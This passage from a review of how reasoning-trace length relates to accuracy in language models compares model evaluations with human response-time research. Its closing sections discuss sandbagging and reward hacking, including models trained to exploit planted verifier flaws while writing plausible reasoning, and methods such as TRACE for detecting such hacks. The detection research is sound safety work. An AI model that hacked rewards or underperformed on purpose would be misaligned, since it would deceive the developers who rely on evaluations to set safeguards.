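In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found that longer answers were more often wrong across six mathematics benchmarks, especially above 10,000 tokens. Answers near the limit of about 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong, but the pattern also held among answers that finished well before it, so the limit can't be the whole explanation. Differences in difficulty could explain the whole pattern, because the researchers pooled problems from the fairly easy MATH500 with problems from the much harder AIME.

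*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's wrong answers were longer than its correct ones on three sets of mathematics problems, and *MolecularIQ* (2026) reports the same pattern for the ten best models on a chemistry benchmark. The main exception is *KAIO* (2025), a set of difficult Korean questions. GPT-5 averaged 8,807 tokens on the questions it got right and 5,532 on those it got wrong, while Qwen3-32B averaged 10,931 when right and 6,570 when wrong. Most of the other models showed no detectable difference.

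Pooling also makes it hard to compare models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorts each model's MATH500 answers into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaks at 93% in the third and fourth groups and drops to 44% in the longest. Qwen3-30B-Thinking still gets 84% right in its longest group, a few points below its peak. The paper interprets a long trace as a sign of trouble in DeepSeek-R1 but not in the Qwen model. However, each model's longest group probably contains the problems that were hardest for it, so the Qwen model may just be better at hard problems.

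### Repeated attempts at one question

Studies that take several answers to each question from one model avoid this problem. In *ShorterBetter*, Yi, Wang and Li (2025) took 10 answers to each of 150 mathematics problems from two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For each problem that a model got right on some attempts and wrong on others, they compared the average lengths of its right and wrong answers. Wrong answers averaged 5,541 tokens longer for the model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,910 tokens longer for the one with 7 billion.

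These gaps are very large, but a token cap may account for much of them. Yi and colleagues generally allowed 16,000 tokens in their evaluations. Suppose right answers average 5,000 tokens, half of the wrong answers do too, and the other half loop until they reach the cap. Wrong answers would then average 5,500 tokens more than right ones, entirely because of the looping.

In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) collected 10 answers to each question from each of two models with 1.5 billion parameters, ranked each model's answers to a question from shortest to longest, and calculated the accuracy at each rank. A distilled DeepSeek model was most accurate on its fourth-shortest answers to school arithmetic problems and its second-shortest answers to competition problems. DeepScaleR, a version of the same model with further reinforcement learning, was most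 accurate on its second-shortest answers to arithmetic problems and its shortest answers to competition problems. In all four cases, accuracy declined among the longest answers. The limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer probably contributed to this decline, since wrong answers to the competition problems averaged more than 6,000 tokens.

Su and colleagues also found that the models wrote more on harder questions only up to a point. When a model never got a question right, its answers could be almost any length. This might explain the exception in *KAIO*, because a model that often fails its hardest questions after a short attempt can have shorter wrong answers overall.

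*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* covers the widest range of models, with ten tested on 300 mathematics problems and 198 science questions. For most of the models, shorter attempts at the same question were right more often than longer ones. This relation was most consistent on hard mathematics problems. On easier ones, some DeepSeek models did better when they wrote more. *Re²* (2026), which uses 128 answers per problem, also reports that longer answers to the same problem were less accurate.

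Length may predict errors mainly because longer traces contain more false starts. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, a language model converted each trace into a graph of steps and marked the steps in abandoned approaches. The share of abandoned steps predicted errors in all ten models and both subjects, more consistently than length did. *Re²* similarly suggests that when a model reasons poorly early on, it writes more but rarely recovers. An attempt that starts with a workable method can therefore be both shorter and more likely to succeed.

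### Questions a model sometimes solves

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, sampled 64 answers to each question from three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They measured each answer's length relative to the model's right answers to the same question:

z = (length − mean length of right answers) / standard deviation of those lengths

They then grouped questions by how often the model solved them. Accuracy was high at nearly every length on questions the model solved more than 75% of the time, and low at every length on those it solved 25% of the time or less. Length made a clear difference only on the questions in between, where accuracy peaked at z = 0 or slightly below and fell on both sides. He et al. found broadly similar patterns in two Gemma 4 models and a distilled Llama model, though not always as clearly.

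Arithmetic partly explains the contrast between these groups. If extra length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.5 on every question, accuracy falls from 50% to 38% on a question of medium difficulty but only from 98% to 97% on an easy one. Many of the easy questions couldn't have shown any effect, since Qwen3-8B got 357 of its 425 easy MATH500 questions right on all 64 attempts. The middle group was also small, with 23 questions for this model on MATH500 and at most 82 in any of the six combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark.

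Accuracy can peak slightly below z = 0 if wrong answers are somewhat longer on average than right ones and vary more in length. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time. Its right answers have a mean z of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its wrong answers have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. If both are normally distributed, accuracy changes with length as follows.

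| z | −2 | −1 | −0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45% | 60% | 62% | 61% | 49% | 25% |

Longer attempts tend to be correct less often, with a correlation between length and correctness of about −0.19. But very short attempts do worse than those of ordinary length, presumably because some of them stop before the model has done the necessary work. A correlation alone would not show this drop among very short attempts.

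### People and models on the same puzzles

Wang compared people with reasoning models using the data that de Varda and colleagues had released. The analysis uses a regression with item fixed effects, which means that each item has its own constant:

log duration = item constant + test taker constant + β × correct + error

Duration is response time for people and trace length for models. The item constant accounts for whatever makes an item take longer for everyone. "Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If β is positive, right attempts at an item last longer on average than wrong ones.

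| Task | β for people | β for models | Difference in a joint regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC visual puzzles | 0.24 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| Intuitive reasoning | 0.10 | −0.33 | −0.41 |
| Relational reasoning | 0.42 | 0.31 | −0.97 |

On the visual puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts were about 31% longer than their successful ones. The pattern was the same for intuitive reasoning, though the estimate for people was not statistically significant.

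Without the item constants, people's successes and failures on the puzzles took almost equally long. On any one puzzle, successes took longer than failures, but easy puzzles were both quicker and more often solved, which offset the difference. Models' failed traces were typically 2.2 times as long as their successful ones across all puzzles but only 1.3 times as long on the same puzzle, so much of the pooled gap came from differences in difficulty.

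People's quick failures seem to come partly from giving up. The quickest quarter of their failed attempts had a median of 16 edits to the grid, and the slowest quarter had 79. Controlling for the number of edits roughly halves β for people, from 0.24 to 0.13. Wang suggests that people stop when further work no longer seems worth the effort, as in the model by Much and colleagues, while reasoning models keep going as though another step might still help. The models' failed traces also contained more hedging words, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful traces of similar length.

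### Limits of the comparison

The last column of the table comes from a regression in which people and models share one constant per item. For the visual puzzles, the difference is −0.66 (95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.50). This is strong evidence that people and models differ, but the difference is larger in size than the −0.51 gap between the separate estimates.

This is probably because the joint regression contains many more human attempts, so its item constants mostly reflect how long each item takes people. If a puzzle takes the models unusually long compared with people, and most of the models fail it, the regression will attribute some of the extra length to failure instead of to the puzzle. The separate regressions are a better guide to how the models' successes and failures differ.

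On relational reasoning, the sign of β for models depends on the regression. When models have their own item constants, their right answers are longer (β = 0.31), but in the joint regression they are shorter (β = −0.50). Each of the six models made only five to eight errors on this task, so neither estimate is reliable.

A more basic limit is that each model attempted each item only once. β for models therefore can't come from comparing a model's right and wrong attempts at the same item, only from comparing different models on that item. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 solves a puzzle in 8,000 tokens and QwQ-32B fails it after 15,000. Even if the analyst allows for QwQ-32B's usual wordiness, the puzzle may be especially hard for that model, and a successful attempt by QwQ-32B might have been just as long. The human estimate has the same weakness because the data don't identify the participants, so the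 longer, successful attempts may come from more persistent or more careful people.

The studies with repeated samples don't have this problem, and they also mostly find that failed attempts have longer traces. But their evidence comes largely from mathematics, so the result for visual puzzles is still based on comparing models.

### How abler models can write more

Xu and colleagues found with LaRT that more capable models write longer traces. That correlation is across different models, while the evidence that longer attempts fail more often comes from repeated sampling, which compares one model's attempts at one question. Both patterns can hold at once, as in this invented example of two models that each attempt the same question 100 times.

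| Model | Correct | Average tokens when right | Average tokens when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abler | 80% | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| Weaker | 20% | 2,000 | 3,000 |

Each model's failures are 50% longer than its successes, but the more capable model averages 6,600 tokens and the weaker one 2,800. If an analyst pools both models' attempts, right answers average 5,200 tokens and wrong ones 4,200. Pooling models can therefore hide the fact that each model's failures are longer, while pooling questions can exaggerate how much longer they are.

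A higher effort setting can also improve accuracy. At high effort, o3-mini was about 4 percentage points more accurate than at medium effort, even though its longer traces were wrong more often at both settings.

More capable models don't always write more, either. In the study by Su and colleagues, DeepScaleR was more accurate than the distilled DeepSeek model on both sets of questions. Its correct answers were about twice as long as the other model's on arithmetic (1,375 tokens against 667) but shorter on competition problems (2,460 against 2,907). Based on these two models alone, the relation between ability and length would be positive for arithmetic and negative for competition problems.

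### Conditional independence

Repeated attempts by the same model at the same item directly test conditional independence, which LaRT assumes. Ability, speed, difficulty and time intensity stay constant across these attempts, so any link between length and correctness violates the assumption. Analysts of human tests often find such violations, but they usually have to estimate these quantities first.

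The repeated-sampling studies suggest that the assumption is false for most of the models they tested, at least on questions that a model sometimes gets wrong. But the effect on LaRT's ability scores may be small. Suppose a model's wrong answers are always twice as long as its right ones, and it gets 12 of 30 items right instead of 18. Its average log length rises by 0.2 × ln 2, or 0.14, so it counts as slower and therefore more able under LaRT. With φ = 1, ρ = −0.9 and I = 10, as in the earlier example of padded traces, this raises its estimated ability by about 0.04, while getting six fewer items right lowers it by about 0.5.

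Xu and colleagues found that more able models write more, and longer failures can't explain this either. Weaker models fail more often, so if failures are longer, this should make weaker models write more. Without this effect, the correlation between ability and speed might have been even more strongly negative.

### What repeated sampling can identify

With many attempts by one model at each item, an analyst could replace conditional independence with an estimate of how length and correctness are related:

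log-odds of a right answer = η + δz

Each model-item pair has its own η, which accounts for how hard the item is for that model. The variable z is an attempt's length relative to the model's average on that item, in standard deviations, and δ measures how much the odds of success change with length. Because very short attempts can also do badly, the analyst should probably add a z² term so that the odds of success can peak at an intermediate length.

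This method requires a lot of data. If a model gets half of 16 attempts right, the difference in average length between its right and wrong answers has a standard error of about 0.5 standard deviations. The error falls to 0.25 with 64 attempts, but is about 0.42 if the model gets 90% of those right. A question that the model always solves gives no information about δ, so evaluators would usually have to combine results from many questions of suitable difficulty. The competition benchmarks in these studies have few such questions for the strongest models of late 2026. Otherwise, the method is practical even for commercial models with hidden traces, because it needs only token counts and scored answers.

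Like the other observational results, δ wouldn't show the effect of changing how long the model reasons. For example, if an attempt is long because the model is recovering from a bad start, cutting it short would only remove its remaining chance of success.

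## Experiments that change how long a model reasons

Because a model sets the length of its own attempts, an evaluator has to change how long it reasons to trace a speed-accuracy tradeoff. Psychologists have changed how long people take to respond for decades, and their methods carry over to reasoning models fairly well.

### Deadlines for people

In *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, Heitz (2014) recommends that experimenters control people's pace, to separate their caution from the difficulty of the task. Letting people choose their own pace also leaves experimenters without data on accuracy at short times, as *Bayesian adaptive model estimation to solve the speed accuracy tradeoff problem* points out, because people mostly answer once they feel confident.

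One solution is to set a deadline. In an experiment from *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans*, 21 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. With no time pressure, they took a median of 1.19 seconds and were right 86.8% of the time. When they faced a heavy penalty for taking longer than 1.4 seconds, their median time fell to 0.70 seconds and their accuracy to 77.8%. The judgments were equally difficult in both conditions, so the loss of accuracy came from hurrying.

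With several deadlines, the experimenter can plot accuracy against time. The points often follow a curve that rises quickly and then levels off:

accuracy at time t = c + (m − c) × (1 − exp(−r(t − s)))

Here c is chance accuracy, s is the time at which accuracy starts to rise above chance, r is how fast it rises, and m is its peak. Heitz describes an experiment in which people identified a letter surrounded by distracting letters, with deadlines from 0.2 to 0.7 seconds. On the harder items, people with low and high working memory capacity had similar values of s and m, but those with low capacity had a lower r, so they needed more time to reach the same accuracy, which a single average score could not have shown.

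A known deadline can change how people approach the task. Experimenters can avoid this with a response signal, a cue to answer that comes at an unpredictable moment. One study that Heitz cites found surprisingly similar curves with the two methods.

Heitz also simulated an experiment with three deadlines, in which accuracy rose from 50% to 70% to 90% as the deadline got longer. Within each deadline, slower answers could be more accurate, less accurate or equally accurate, depending on whether errors tended to be faster or slower than correct answers. Extra time can therefore help even when the slowest answers are the least accurate, as with o3-mini.

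### Cutting a trace and reading off an answer

An evaluator can cut a reasoning model's trace at a chosen token, add text that closes the reasoning, and see which answer the model gives. This resembles a response signal, because the model gets no advance notice of the cut. The evaluator can also cut the same trace at many points.

Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, used this method on three Qwen3 models (4, 8 and 14 billion parameters) and on gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The main questions were the 198 in GPQA Diamond, which have four options, and 500 from MMLU-Pro, a broad academic benchmark with up to ten options per question. After each cut, they took the answer letter that the model rated most probable. On finished traces, this letter matched the model's own answer at least 98.3% of the time. The main results also held when the models wrote a short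 answer instead.

If a trace had finished before the cut, they kept its answer. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B on MMLU-Pro.

| Cut after (tokens) | Traces still running | Accuracy of those traces | Accuracy of all traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50.4% | 50.4% |
| 512 | 80.6% | 52.4% | 60.0% |
| 2,048 | 31.0% | 50.3% | 70.8% |
| 8,192 | 5.8% | 51.7% | 76.6% |
| No cut | None | None | 76.8% |

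The curve for human deadlines fits the last column well. If accuracy starts at 50.4%, peaks at 76.8% and closes half of the remaining gap every 900 tokens, the formula predicts about 59%, 71% and 77% at the three cuts. The same formula fits GPQA Diamond less well, because accuracy there keeps rising slowly after 2,048 tokens. Sudden jumps in accuracy at different times on different questions could also produce a smooth average, so the curve doesn't show that the model improves steadily on each question.

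Carlon and colleagues tested whether the gains came from the content of the reasoning or just from the extra text in the prompt by replacing each cut trace with one of three controls of the same length. For Qwen3-14B, accuracy averaged over several cuts and both benchmarks was 52% with the original trace, 43% with its tokens shuffled, 39% with random tokens and 34% with part of a trace from another question. The original reasoning clearly helped. Coherent reasoning about the wrong question led to lower accuracy than shuffled or random tokens, perhaps because it pointed towards a particular answer.

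### The traces that keep running

In the table, the group of traces still running changes from row to row. The model finishes many of the easier questions early, so those that remain at a late cut are mostly harder. Because of this selection by survival, reasoning past 512 tokens could still help even though accuracy in the group stays near 50%.

The effect is stronger on GPQA Diamond. Qwen3-14B's accuracy over all 198 questions rose from 53.5% when its reasoning was cut at 2,048 tokens to 59.1% when it was cut at 8,192. Among the traces still running at each cut, however, accuracy fell from 44.1% to 29.7%. Only 18.7% of traces were still running at 8,192 tokens. An analyst who looked only at the traces still running at each cut would conclude that the extra reasoning did harm.

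The MMLU-Pro percentages also allow a comparison that avoids this problem. At 2,048 tokens, 345 of the 500 traces had finished, and 276 of those (80%) were right. The other 155 were still running, and 78 of them (50%) gave the right answer when cut off at that point. Final accuracy was 76.8%, or 384 correct traces, so 108 of the 155 (70%) were right once they had finished.

The long traces were therefore less accurate than the short ones (70% against 80%), consistent with the observational studies. But cutting the long traces off at 2,048 tokens would have lowered their accuracy by another 20 points. For these questions, at least, a long trace was a sign of difficulty, and the extra reasoning helped.

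### Telling the model about the limit

People usually respect a deadline, and in the experiment with moving dots the typical participant missed it on only 0.14% of trials. Qwen3-14B adjusted much less when its prompt announced a limit. On GPQA Diamond, its median trace was 4,487 tokens under the ordinary prompt, 3,925 with an announced limit of 16,384, and 3,741 with an announced limit of 512. It kept within the 512-token limit on 1.9% of attempts. When traces were cut at the same length, the announcement changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +2.0 points, and only one of the eight differences was clearly above zero.

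An instruction to be very concise and reach a usable answer quickly worked better. On MMLU-Pro, it cut the median trace length from 1,083 tokens to 679 and raised accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%. Part of the gain came from finishing sooner. But accuracy was also 2.7 points higher in pairs of attempts where neither trace had finished, so the instruction seems to have changed how the model reasoned as well as when it stopped.

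In a separate and less carefully recorded set of runs, the instruction to be concise raised MMLU-Pro accuracy by 4.9 points at 512 tokens but lowered it by 2.7 points at 16,384. Psychologists find the same kind of speed-accuracy tradeoff in people.

### Comparing effort settings at the same length

Carlon and colleagues also ran the gpt-oss models at low, medium and high effort. They let the model finish at low or medium effort, then cut its high-effort trace for the same question to the same length. The lower setting was more accurate in all eight comparisons, by 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, for example, gpt-oss-120b was right 75.5% of the time at low effort and 49.2% of the time when its high-effort traces were cut to the same length.

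This compares finished reasoning with reasoning that had usually barely started, because the lower setting determined the stopping point. Cutting traces at a fixed 512 tokens is a fairer test. The lower settings still did better, by 2.8 to 19.0 points, but mostly because they had finished. In the largest case, gpt-oss-120b at low effort on GPQA Diamond, 15.8 of the 19.0 points came from questions where low effort had finished and high effort had not. When neither trace had finished, none of the eight differences was clearly distinguishable from zero.

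High effort can be more accurate when the model has time to finish, but a model limited to 500 tokens could use them better at low effort. Cutting high-effort traces at 500 tokens therefore underestimates what the model can do within that limit. The setting also affects the reasoning from the start. Given only the first 64 tokens of a trace, a simple text classifier identified which of the three settings had produced it with 70% accuracy.

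The model was also sometimes confidently wrong at the lower settings. It gave the correct option a probability below one in 10,000 in 21% to 36% of the finished traces, compared with 0.2% to 12% of the high-effort traces cut short at the same length. An evaluation that scores probabilities instead of chosen answers could therefore favour the traces that were cut short.

### Cutting traces into tenths

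In January 2026, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues tested the same five models with each trace cut at every tenth of its length (*Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*). Every trace contributes to every point on the resulting curve, so there is no selection by survival. However, half of a trace might be 300 tokens on one question and 10,000 on another, so the curve doesn't show what a model can do with a particular token budget.

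Across models, accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose from 31–42% with no reasoning to 49–73% with the full trace, with the steepest gains after 60% of the trace. Qwen3-8B's accuracy, however, fell substantially between 90% and 100% of the trace, because a formatting pattern in 27% of its traces pushed the forced answer towards option A. An evaluator who didn't check for this could mistake a fault in how answers are read for overthinking.

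Models answered 7% to 11% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly with no reasoning but incorrectly with the full trace. On MMLU-Pro, this happened on 4% to 5% of questions. Ballon and colleagues suggest that extended reasoning sometimes leads models to wrong answers on harder questions. But a model that guesses at random among four options will be right a quarter of the time on questions it later gets wrong. The models' final error rates on GPQA Diamond were 27% to 51%, so lucky guesses alone could produce reversals on about 7% to 13% of questions. The GPQA figures are therefore little evidence that extended reasoning does harm. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, chance would explain reversals on only 2% to 4% of questions.

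### Making a model continue

An evaluator can cut a trace to test the effect of less reasoning, but testing the effect of more requires keeping the model going after it would have stopped. Budget forcing, a method that Muennighoff and colleagues published in 2025, does this by preventing the model from ending its reasoning. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) cites that work among evidence that extra computation can improve mathematical performance. It also cites a 2025 paper by Gema and colleagues as evidence that longer reasoning can make performance worse, an effect called inverse scaling.

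Experiments from 2026 also find both effects. Carlon and colleagues took traces from Qwen3-14B that had ended in a wrong answer, cut them at 512, 2,048 or 8,192 tokens, and let the model continue reasoning with a new budget of tens of thousands of tokens. It then gave the right answer 27% to 38% of the time and its original wrong answer 37% to 51% of the time. When it had to answer immediately at the cut, it was right 20% to 30% of the time. Some of the improvement probably comes from having a second attempt, since a model that fails a question once may solve it the next time.

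The immediate answers also suggest that some of these traces had a right answer and then lost it. On MMLU-Pro, 26% of the traces that ended in a wrong answer would have given the right one at 512 tokens, well above the 10% expected from blind guessing. But accuracy over all traces rises after that point, so the model gained more right answers than it lost.

A model may do better to start again than to continue a mistaken line of reasoning. Ballon and colleagues took one model's unfinished traces that were heading for a wrong answer and gave them to another, usually stronger model. On GPQA Diamond, the second model reached the right answer in 43% to 68% of cases when it received the first 20% of the trace, but only 26% to 50% when it received 80%. The 80% group may contain more hard questions, because the first model was still wrong on them late in its trace. However, the second model also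 repeated the first model's error more often after reading more of its reasoning, which suggests that it is difficult to recover from a long mistaken trace.

McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, prompted models to continue after each submitted answer. In one condition, the models were not told whether they were right. Each could refine its answer or try another approach until it ran out of tokens or kept repeating itself. Allowing repeated submissions raised scores on all five benchmarks tested this way. However, the main analysis counts a task as solved if any submission is correct, so a model is not penalized for abandoning a correct answer. When the researchers scored only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often reached a good answer and then made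 it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, models kept their correct solutions and scores did not fall.

### Ability at a budget

A score from any of these experiments measures what a model can do within some limit. The table shows MMLU-Pro accuracy at different cuts for three of the models Carlon and colleagues tested.

| Cut after (tokens) | Qwen3-14B | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
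|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.4% | 43.4% | 48.4% |
| 512 | 60.0% | 64.1% | 71.2% |
| 2,048 | 70.8% | 71.1% | 78.0% |
| 8,192 | 76.6% | 72.9% | 78.4% |

Qwen3-14B scores four points below gpt-oss-20b with a budget of 512 tokens and four points above it with 8,192. With 500 questions, neither gap is large enough to be certain, and the two models' tokens are not exactly the same size. Still, which model is more able depends on the budget here. The budget can also matter more than the choice of model. Cutting Qwen3-14B off at 512 tokens instead of 8,192 lowers its accuracy by 17 points, more than twice the gap between it and the much smaller Qwen3-4B when both finish.

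An ordinary test reveals only one point on each person's curve of ability against speed, van der Linden's θ(τ). An evaluator can measure several points for a model and use an IRT formula with a budget B:

P(correct within B) = Φ(a(θ(B) − b))

Researchers can also fix the accuracy and measure the time. *Neither measurement error nor speed–accuracy trade-offs explain the difficulty of establishing attentional control as a psychometric construct* describes a test of attention whose deadline shortens when people do well and lengthens when they make too many mistakes. The final deadline is the score. If the target were 70% on MMLU-Pro, gpt-oss-120b would reach it at the 512-token cut, Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b at 2,048, and Qwen3-8B at 8,192. Qwen3-4B, which scores 69.5% without a cut, would just miss it. This score is easy to interpret, but a different target could change the order of the models.

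The token budget also matters for tasks that involve tools. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the total budget, which includes the text that models read, from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by an average of 11.7 points. The size of this gain is uncertain because the sample had only 12 problems. On HealthBench, going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added just 0.3 points. Newer models usually benefited more from large budgets, so a comparison at a small budget can understate progress between generations.

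### Separate test takers or one curve

The simplest way to include budgets in an evaluation is to treat each effort setting as a separate test taker. Epoch AI lists results this way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 66% on GPQA Diamond without extended reasoning and 77% at each of three reasoning budgets (16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens). On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, it scored 68% without extended reasoning and 86%, 90% and 91% at those budgets. Such entries describe the options users have, and evaluators can obtain them even if the provider hides the reasoning trace.

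These entries cause problems in a joint model such as LaRT. Suppose ability and speed are unrelated across models and each has a standard deviation of 1. Each model appears at three effort settings, and each step up in effort raises ability by 0.5 and lowers speed by 1. The correlation between ability and speed over all entries is then about −0.24. LaRT would therefore raise its ability estimates for wordy models, even though they are no more able than concise ones. The entries also aren't independent, so an analyst should at least group them by model.

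McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance as a function of computation, across the same wide range of budgets for every model. The resulting curve shows where the ranking of models changes and whether they are still improving at the largest budget. The curve takes more resources to produce than a single score, and cutting reasoning traces short requires access that most commercial providers don't give. Evaluators without that access can still impose a cap and count unfinished responses as failures, but this gives no credit for what the model had worked out before it reached the cap.

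An evaluator can also combine the two approaches by drawing a curve for each effort setting and reporting the accuracy of the best setting at each budget. For gpt-oss-120b, that would mean using low effort for small budgets and higher settings at budgets where they are more accurate. Choosing the best setting on one set of questions and measuring its accuracy on another would keep lucky results from inflating the reported accuracy. Which budgets matter most depends on the purpose of the evaluation. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that in a safety evaluation, results at large budgets indicate what well-resourced users could achieve, and results at small budgets indicate what people with less to spend could achieve.

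## Guessing, shortcuts and sandbagging in language models

A model can get an item wrong because it tried and could not solve it, because it guessed, or because it failed on purpose. It can also get an item right by using a shortcut, such as a hint in the prompt, instead of the reasoning that the item should test. Scores don't distinguish these cases, so it would be useful if reasoning length did.

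Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability on an evaluation. Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so they might release a sandbagging model with too few safeguards.

Research on people suggests a different pattern for each case. The table sets these patterns beside the evidence from language models.

| Case | Time in people | Accuracy in people | Pattern across items | Evidence from language models |
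|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries but cannot answer | Ordinary or long | Low | Errors increase with difficulty | Failed attempts usually have longer traces |
| Guesses | Very short | At chance | Difficulty makes no difference | Guesses can follow long traces |
| Takes a shortcut | Short | High | Hard items are no harder than easy ones | Length missed most shortcuts, early answers caught many |
| Fails on purpose | Long | Low, sometimes below chance | Failures even on very easy items | Small models did not fall below chance, length apparently untested |

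The human version of a shortcut would be a candidate who has seen the answer key.

### Guessing after long reasoning

People guess rapidly when they lack time or motivation, but a language model can write thousands of tokens, fail to find a solution and then pick an option anyway. On the invented Italian words, for example, o4-mini reasoned before every answer, but under some prompts it repeated its choice no more consistently than if it had tossed a coin.

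A model may also settle on an answer before it reasons. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examines a model that predicts future events, where every answer is partly a guess. When the researchers made the model answer immediately, it gave its usual answer on 67% of the questions. Reasoning mostly made it more confident in the answer it already favoured, and slightly improved its accuracy on hard but answerable questions. A long trace from this model is therefore weak evidence that it reached its answer by reasoning.

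Short traces are also a poor sign of guessing. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-14B answered correctly more often when its traces were shorter, so a rapid-guessing threshold borrowed from human tests would flag some of its most reliable answers as guesses.

Chance accuracy is no help on questions without answer options, because a blind guess is almost never right. The testing firm Artificial Analysis instead lets models decline to answer. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions, the "hallucination rate" is

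incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

This is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully correct. In November 2026, the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The lowest rates on the benchmark's current page are 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third with 8%. A low rate shows that a model often declines to answer when it doesn't know, but it is little evidence of how much the model knows.

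The model with the best overall score, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so about 12% of its answers are wrong, and the remaining 9% are partly correct or not attempted. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't get fully right, is therefore about 12/21, or 57%. It ranks first because it answers so many questions correctly, even though it answers wrongly more often than it declines.

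A model may give a wrong answer because it is guessing or because it has learned something false, such as a wrong date. An evaluator can check which by asking the same question 20 times. If the answers vary, the model is probably guessing, and if it gives the same wrong date every time, it has probably learned that date. The token counts from those attempts would also show whether the model's guesses are shorter or longer than its other answers.

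### Cutting a trace to find a shortcut

During reinforcement learning, a program called a verifier typically checks the model's answers and rewards the ones that pass. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the task or the verifier to earn the reward without solving the problem. The model may mention the trick in its reasoning trace, but a hack is much harder to notice when the trace looks like an ordinary solution.

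Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) studied such hidden hacks in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* by training models on tasks with planted flaws. In one set of mathematics problems, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the verifier accepted any negative number. The models learned to exploit both flaws while writing plausible reasoning.

Their detection method, TRACE, relies on the idea that a shortcut makes the answer available early:

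1. Cut the finished trace at several percentages of its length.
2. At each cut, make the model answer immediately. For mathematics, do this five times.
3. Calculate the share of these answers that earn the reward.
4. Plot that share against the percentage of the trace, and take the area under the curve as the score.

Suppose the cuts come at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. A model that copies the ID number might earn the reward 80% of the time at the first cut and 100% at every later one, which gives an area of 0.98. A model that works the problem out might earn it 0%, 0%, 20%, 40% and 100% of the time, which gives an area of 0.28. Wang, Joshi and colleagues assumed that the model did not hack before training, and they flagged a response if its score was higher than the model's average from that stage.

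To check the flags, the researchers needed to know which responses were really hacks. For the planted answers, they replaced the correct hint with a wrong one and counted a response as a hack if the model then failed.

They measured detection by the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most hacks and raises few false alarms. In a test with one trained model, TRACE scored close to 1.0 on mathematics, while a large language model that read the traces scored about 0.7. On programming problems, TRACE scored 0.6 and the language model scored below 0.1. TRACE also helped to find a loophole that the investigator had not specified. Another language model compared the responses that TRACE had scored high with those it had scored low, and identified the ID numbers as the loophole.

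Trace length did not work as a detector of hacking. During training, it changed in much the same way whether or not the model was learning to hack, presumably because the hacking models still wrote out full solutions. The one exception was the smallest model, which stopped writing reasoning altogether when the verifier accepted any program containing the word "else". TRACE can't score a missing trace, but counting tokens would have revealed the change.

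### Later tests of early answers

TRACE did less well in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the original TRACE paper. TRACE scored about 60% on logic questions and on code, and at most 53% early in mathematics training, before hacking was widespread. The paper's new method, which uses the model's gradients, scored about 80% on logic and code but requires access to the model's weights.

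These F1 scores depend on how common hacking is. If half of the responses are hacks, a detector that flags every response scores 67%, so a score of 60% may not be good. The early mathematics result is more worrying, because developers would most like to discover a loophole before the model relies on it.

TRACE also needs a verifier. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Self-Commitment Latency* by comparing each early answer with the model's final answer. They gave a small Qwen model 50 school arithmetic problems, once normally and once with the correct answer as a hint. At each cut they sampled five answers and recorded the first point at which at least four matched the final answer. The median was 73% of the way through ordinary traces and 3% through hinted ones. The ordinary trace reached this point later in 43 of the 50 pairs.

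The difference is clear, but it doesn't show that the model used the hint while reasoning. The hint was still in the prompt when the model had to answer early, so a model that had ignored the hint and solved the problem could also have copied the hint at that point. The original TRACE experiments are more convincing here because Wang, Joshi and colleagues gave the same prompts, with the same hidden answers, to models trained without loopholes.

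### Early answers without cheating

A model can reach its answer early because it learned the subject in training. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) made DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b answer at different points in their reasoning traces on MMLU-Redux, a broad academic test that relies mainly on recall, and on the harder GPQA Diamond. They also trained classifiers to predict the final answer from the models' internal states.

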